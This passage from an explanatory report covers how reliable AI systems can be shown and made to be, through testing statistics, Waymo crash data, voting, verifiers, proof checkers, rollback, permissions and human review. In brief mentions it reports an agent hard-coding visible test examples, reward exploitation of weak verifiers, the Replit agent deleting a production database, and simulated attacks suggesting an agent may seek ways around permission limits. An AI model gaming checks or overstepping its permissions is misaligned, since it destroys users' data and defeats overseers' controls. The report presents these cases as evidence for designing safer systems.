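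They also put the point in terms of belief. Someone who starts without a strong opinion about a system, and then sees it run for a certain time without failing, should expect only about an even chance that it will run for as long again. In a simple version of the argument, every constant failure rate is equally plausible at the start. After T clean hours, the chance of surviving another x hours is then

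T / (T + x).

With T = 1,000, the chance of another 1,000 clean hours is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. The chance of a billion more is about one in a million.

A person who had good reason beforehand to expect extreme reliability would reach a more favourable conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini considered possible reasons, including a careful development process, experience with similar products and mathematical proof. They concluded that these could strengthen a case but could not justify confidence at the level of one failure in a billion hours. Systems that reliable may exist, but nobody could demonstrate their reliability before using them. A company that can tolerate one failed refund in 1,000 can establish by testing that its system meets that lower standard.

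But testing takes time, and the count applies only to the system tested, as Pan and colleagues argue. For example, on ShellBench, GPT-6.2 Astra had a lower average pass rate than the older GPT-6 Astra (58.8% against 62.5%), although the newer model did better at the highest effort setting. Changing the scaffold can make an even bigger difference. Koc and colleagues found that GPT-6.1 Sol passed 64.7% of runs in the Hermes scaffold and 53.2% in Claude Code.

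Test results from an old version still help predict how a new one will perform, particularly if the change is small. But a tester who carries over the count of 30,000 clean runs is assuming that the update introduced no new failures, which is what the tests need to establish. A company that updates its agent every month has to finish a full round of tests each month or accept a weaker claim about reliability.

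Changes outside the agent have the same effect. A supplier may rename a field in its database, or customers may start asking for something new. Rabanser and colleagues therefore recommend rerunning the same tests at regular intervals, even if nobody has changed the agent.

### The evidence from driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best example of an AI system with a long record of real use. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was lower. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Kalra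 and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish the cars' safety before the public started using them.

Ten years later, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has almost reached that distance in ordinary service. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that its cars have driven 271 million miles without a human driver. If none of those miles had involved a death, the 95% upper bound would be 1.11 deaths per 100 million miles, just above the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. With one death, the bound would be 1.75. So even having no deaths over this distance would not quite prove by itself that the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers.

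Less severe crashes are more common, so the evidence about them is much stronger. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's claim of 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. An 82% reduction of that size implies about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 expected for human drivers. That difference is far too large to be due to chance.

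The numbers for serious injuries are small. Waymo reported 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries through March 2026, or 47 fewer, which implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 50. With only three events, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 82% to 99%, even if the human figure is exactly right. The company's September figure was 95%, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026), which is no real change.

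The company made all of these comparisons itself, and the human benchmark is the hardest part to get right. Human drivers leave many minor collisions unreported, while the operators of automated cars report even slight ones, so a direct comparison would make the cars look worse than they are. Other differences, such as the choice of roads, could make them look better. Loupia calls the results promising but says they depend on the method. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, an article in *The Verge* about an earlier update, mentions safety advocates who question how the company presents its technology to the public.

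An independent study supports the general conclusion but found a smaller effect. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, examined 736 crashes on public roads in which automation was engaged. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that only an estimated 22% were serious enough for a police report. Of these more serious crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people in the same places. Allowing for chance, Waymo's true rate could be between about 1.0 and 1.6, still well below the human rate.

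The 68% is lower than Waymo's 82%, but the figures don't conflict, because the 68% covers all crashes that would warrant a police report and the 82% covers only those with injuries. The reduction also varied by city: it was 76% in Phoenix, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception. An average over several cities is therefore weak evidence of how the cars will perform in a new one.

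Growth can also make a safer system look more dangerous. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet expanded, but that the rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor. A passenger deciding whether to get in needs the rate, while a city planning its emergency services also needs the total.

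The rule that a change voids the count is a problem for cars too. The company had driven about 170 million miles by December 2025, so it drove more than a third of the 271 million after that. The earlier miles may have been driven with different software and on different streets, and pooling them with later ones assumes that the risk has stayed about the same. If the cars have improved, the pooled rate overstates the present risk. If an update made them worse, the pooled rate would be slow to show it.

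AI agents do not yet have a record of this kind, and compiling one would be harder. A car crash is usually easy to recognise, distance measures how much a car has been driven, and its record can be compared with that of human drivers on the same roads. Rabanser and colleagues point out that for agents, the definition of failure, the pattern of use and the operating conditions are all unsettled. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, as in ShellBench, and people can ask it to do almost anything. A company that uses an agent for one job, such as airline refunds, can settle all three by defining a failed refund, sampling its customers' requests and recording which version of the agent handled each one. There is no comparable basis for a general claim that a model is reliable at whatever people ask of it.

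## Building dependable systems from fallible models

When tests show that a model fails too often for a job, a company can wait for a better model or build a system that fails less often than the model inside it. Engineers have long built such systems from unreliable hardware. The same methods work on language models, but only under conditions that much real work does not meet.

### Voting among unreliable parts

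In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures given in 1952 and published in 1956), John von Neumann worked out how to build a dependable machine from parts that sometimes fail. The basic method is to feed the same input to three identical machines and take the answer that at least two give. If each machine is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³, so an error rate of 1% falls to about 0.03%.

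The part that counts the votes can fail too. If it reverses the result with probability ε, the error rate after voting is

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If three inputs and the component that counts their votes each err independently 1% of the time, the majority result is wrong 1.03% of the time, so voting doesn't reduce errors. If the counting component's error rate is 1/6 or more, repeated voting pushes the overall error rate towards 50%, which makes the output worthless. Voting among language models mostly avoids this problem because an ordinary program can count the votes almost perfectly. The problem returns when the answers are essays or computer programs and another language model has to choose among them.

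Voting helps most on long tasks. A model with a 1% chance of error at each step finishes 1,000 steps without a mistake 0.004% of the time. If five independent copies vote on every step, the majority is wrong about once in 100,000 steps, even if all the wrong votes agree, and the system finishes 99% of the time. But if the copies always make the same mistakes, five votes are no better than one. The table shows what happens in between, when some share of the errors affects all the copies at once:

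| Share of errors common to all copies | One vote per step | Three votes | Five votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004% | 74% | 99% |
| 1% | 0.004% | 68% | 90% |
| 10% | 0.004% | 29% | 37% |
| All | 0.004% | 0.004% | 0.004% |

Even if all the copies share only one error in ten, voting loses most of its benefit on a 1,000-step task. Adding more votes would not restore it, because the shared errors alone limit success to 37%.

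### How often models fail together

Repeated runs of one model can be far from independent. Most of GPT-6 Astra's failures in the Thinkingbox tests were on tasks it failed on every run, and voting across runs can't correct those.

Different models often make the same mistakes, which limits how much combining them can improve reliability. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The vote counted weak and strong models equally, which may explain part of the shortfall. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 people guessing at random on four-option questions would do just as well by that measure.

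The problem may grow as models improve, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more correlated errors. Some of the overlap has an obvious cause. Two Llama models, one built on the other, gave the same answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. But for a Google model and one from the company Writer, the figure was 99.87%, and neither company has announced any connection between the models.

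Some apparent shared errors are probably mistakes in the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that all 37 models got wrong. All 37 chose the same option on one of these, and 36 did on six more. A wrong key would produce this pattern, and Vendrow and colleagues found that such mistakes were common in popular benchmarks.

Shared errors also weaken systems in which one model checks another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the chance that two checkers both accept a false claim as

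p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each accepts and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, 1% of false claims get past both. With a correlation of 0.36, 4.2% do.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, using probes to read each model's judgement from its activations. In one test, the average correlation was 0.26 between models from different families and higher between models from the same family. In theory, pairing models from different families should therefore catch slightly more false claims, but the share that got past both models fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different kind of probe, mixing families made the result slightly worse. More accurate checkers would probably help more than more varied ones. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a finding that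 a panel of nine leading models provides only about as much independent information as two independent votes.

### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied voting to the Tower of Hanoi, the disc puzzle on which reasoning models' accuracy had collapsed in Apple's tests. With 20 discs, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system called gpt-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model, separately for each move. Each prompt contained the solution method, the current position of the discs and the previous move. The model had to give the next move and the resulting position, both of which went into the next prompt.

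For each move, the system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and all its wrong answers agree, the chance that the right answer wins is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

The model's error rate was about one in 1,000, so taking its first answer every time would have given it almost no chance of finishing the puzzle. Requiring an answer to lead by three votes cuts the error rate to about one in a billion and raises the chance of completing the whole puzzle to 99.9%. A lead of four would be enough for a puzzle a thousand times longer. The system needed a lead of three and solved the puzzle without a mistake.

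The errors were nearly independent. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, the model never got the same move wrong twice, but in the full run one move took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since long answers were wrong about 10% of the time. Discarding these answers made it rarer for the first two votes on a move to both be wrong.

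The result is good evidence that a small error rate per step need not prevent long tasks, contrary to what LeCun's argument implied. It is weaker evidence about ordinary work. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program can solve the puzzle, and they supplied the method for solving it because they wanted to study execution alone. The puzzle is also unusually easy to split up, because its steps are known in advance and a short prompt can hold everything relevant to the next move. Each move has exactly one right answer, so a program can tell which votes match.

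Repairing a large program is different in all these ways. The next step depends on what the last search found, the important detail could be anywhere in the code, and ten good engineers might write ten different fixes. Giving each call a bigger piece of the work does not solve the problem, because identical answers become rare and the computation needed for voting grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

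Voting also works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. If a model is right 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, requiring a three-vote lead reduces its success rate to 23%. Meyerson and colleagues have begun testing a version in which models split up the task themselves, voting on how to divide it. Early results on multiplying large numbers were promising, though this task also has a single right answer.

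### Generating many answers and checking them

A verifier can pick out a correct answer even when the model rarely produces one. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, and a verifier recognises every correct solution and is sound, meaning it never accepts a wrong one. The chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, and the user never sees the failures. Under these conditions, the model's inconsistency only adds time and expense.

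Subbarao Kambhampati's *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) proposes a general design in which a language model suggests a plan and external programs, or sometimes people, check it. If they find a fault, the model receives the criticism and tries again. The model can also translate plans into a form the checkers can read and help users complete a vague specification. The checkers guarantee that a plan is correct, but only in the respects they check.

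The proposal's title is now dated, since Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more planning puzzles that used ordinary names than a leading conventional planner did. The case for an external check has held up better. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) warns that models checking their own solutions accept wrong ones and reject right ones. Newer models probably do this less, but a model that misunderstands a problem when solving it may well misunderstand it again when checking the solution.

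A system that generates answers until a verifier accepts one can be unreliable if the verifier makes mistakes. Suppose the verifier accepts every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones. If the model is right 5% of the time, 84% of accepted answers are right. If the problem is harder and the model is right only once in 1,000 attempts, that share falls to 9%. Allowing more attempts doesn't raise it, because they also produce more wrong answers for the verifier to accept by mistake.

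This calculation assumes that the model does not exploit the verifier's weaknesses. Reward exploitation makes the system less reliable than calculated, because training against a verifier favours any output that passes, whether or not it is correct. An agent can also exploit a weak check without being trained against it, as when one coding agent in AgentSWE hard-coded the two visible examples into its program.

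### Proof checkers and the 123 libraries

The soundest verifiers in wide use are proof checkers such as Lean and Rocq, which test whether every step of a proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. Kleppmann pointed out in *Prediction* (2025) that it does no harm if a model invents a nonsensical proof, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. Many of the 2026 mathematical results relied on proof checkers.

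When a computer checks a proof, nobody has to read it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely alone for 11 days, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages long, and experts needed months to check it.

The same method works on software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) explains how. Each library already had at least one fuzz harness, a small program that feeds it random inputs to see if it crashes. The project combined the harness and the library into one program, with added checks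 that turn invalid memory accesses into crashes. Software then generated a theorem stating that this program never crashes on any input smaller than 64 MB. Claude wrote a proof, typically about 600,000 lines long, and Rocq checked it.

When Claude found a real bug, it patched the library and proved the theorem for the patched version. It could easily have cheated by rewriting the program to do nothing, so that it could not crash. To discourage this, the project penalised, logged and audited patches. The work covered 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing would be unlikely to find.

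A proof of this kind supports a much stronger claim than testing can, because it covers every input up to the size limit. Users still have to trust the proof checker, the mathematical models of the processor and operating system, and the theorem itself, but they don't have to trust Claude.

The theorem is the weakest of these, because it covers only what the harness does. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library that reads data from a stream. The harness opens the stream, reads once and closes it, and the proof that it never crashes is valid. But the library has a dangerous bug. It doesn't subtract the bytes it has already read, so a program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream will run 16 bytes past the end.

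Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that cover every permitted sequence of calls, and have published them for 29 libraries as open challenges. The harnesses come from a kind of testing for which the group developed some of the earliest methods. Proving theorems about the new harnesses is harder because the proof has to cover sequences of any length.

### Undoing mistakes and asking people

Checking every action in advance is often impossible, so dependable systems also limit the damage from mistakes. One way is rollback, returning to a saved state after something goes wrong. Suppose an agent completes each stage of a ten-stage task correctly 90% of the time. It gets through all ten only 35% of the time. If it has to start over whenever a check at the end fails, it will need about 29 stages of work on average. With a reliable check and a saved state after every stage, it will need about 11.

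Rollback requires someone or something to notice the mistake before its effects spread. It works well for code and databases, which can keep earlier versions, but not for an email that a customer has already read. A delay can help with actions that can't be undone. If a company holds outgoing payments for an hour, an agent or a person can still cancel a wrong one.

Limited permissions work even if nobody notices the mistake. If the Replit agent had been allowed only to read the production database, its command to delete the data would have failed. Permissions also cap losses. An agent that wrongly pays 1% of 10,000 refunds will lose at most $5,000 if the software blocks any refund above $50. But a limit can also block legitimate work, and the simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra suggest that a capable agent may look for a way around it. Permissions therefore need to be tested against the agent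 they are meant to restrain.

Escalation means passing difficult or risky cases to a person. Its value depends on how well the model recognises those cases and how well the person spots the mistakes. Suppose a model makes errors on 100 of 1,000 insurance claims and flags 80 of those 100 for review. If the reviewer spots 70% of the errors in the flagged claims, 56 are corrected and 44 remain. Even a perfect reviewer would leave the 20 errors that the model did not flag.

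Human reviewers can miss a model's errors, as did the participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues and the lawyers who filed invented citations. Neither case shows how often trained reviewers miss errors in routine work, which surely depends on how easy the errors are to see. Assuming that reviewers will catch most errors is unwise without measuring how many they catch, for example by inserting known errors into the cases they review.

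Reviewers are also scarce, and human review becomes the slowest part of a system when a model finds flaws faster than people can confirm them. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Claude Mythos Preview found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. By May 22, 2026, outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726 (90.8%), but only 97 fixes had reached the projects. If the unreviewed reports were equally accurate, they would include about 19,000 real vulnerabilities and 1,900 false alarms, but the reviewed cases may not be typical.

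### Why the model's own reliability still matters

The reliability of the model still matters, because the system around it cannot always make up for its failures. Mathematical proofs are close to an exception. If a checked theorem is the one people wanted, the number of failed attempts before it makes no difference.

Many other tasks have no easy way to check the result. Even in software, Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs, in which a program breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a shop's website that applies a discount twice doesn't crash. Checking is harder still when feedback is slow, as in choosing a research direction. Once an agent has published a customer's private data, no verifier or rollback can help, so work with that kind of risk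 has to be right on the first attempt.

A specification can also be wrong, including when a model writes it. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe a model that had to translate into Lean the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model's translation required x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Since anything follows from an impossible assumption, Lean would accept a proof of the false result. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, also cite a study in which Lean accepted 89.5% of an agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning.

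Specialists can make related mistakes. Cody Gunton, writing for the Ethereum Foundation, examined the formal verification of parts of SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that a computation ran correctly. The verification had established strong security properties, but it also had gaps that nobody knew about when its developers announced it.

A more reliable model improves a system even when it has a verifier. With the verifier that accepts 1% of wrong answers, a model that is right 90% of the time would raise the share of accepted answers that are right to 99.9%. It would also need only one or two attempts per problem, compared with about 20 for a model that is right 5% of the time. An average attempt by GPT-6 Astra on ShellBench cost $1.10. At that price, each solved problem would cost $1.22 with the more reliable model and $22 with the less reliable one.
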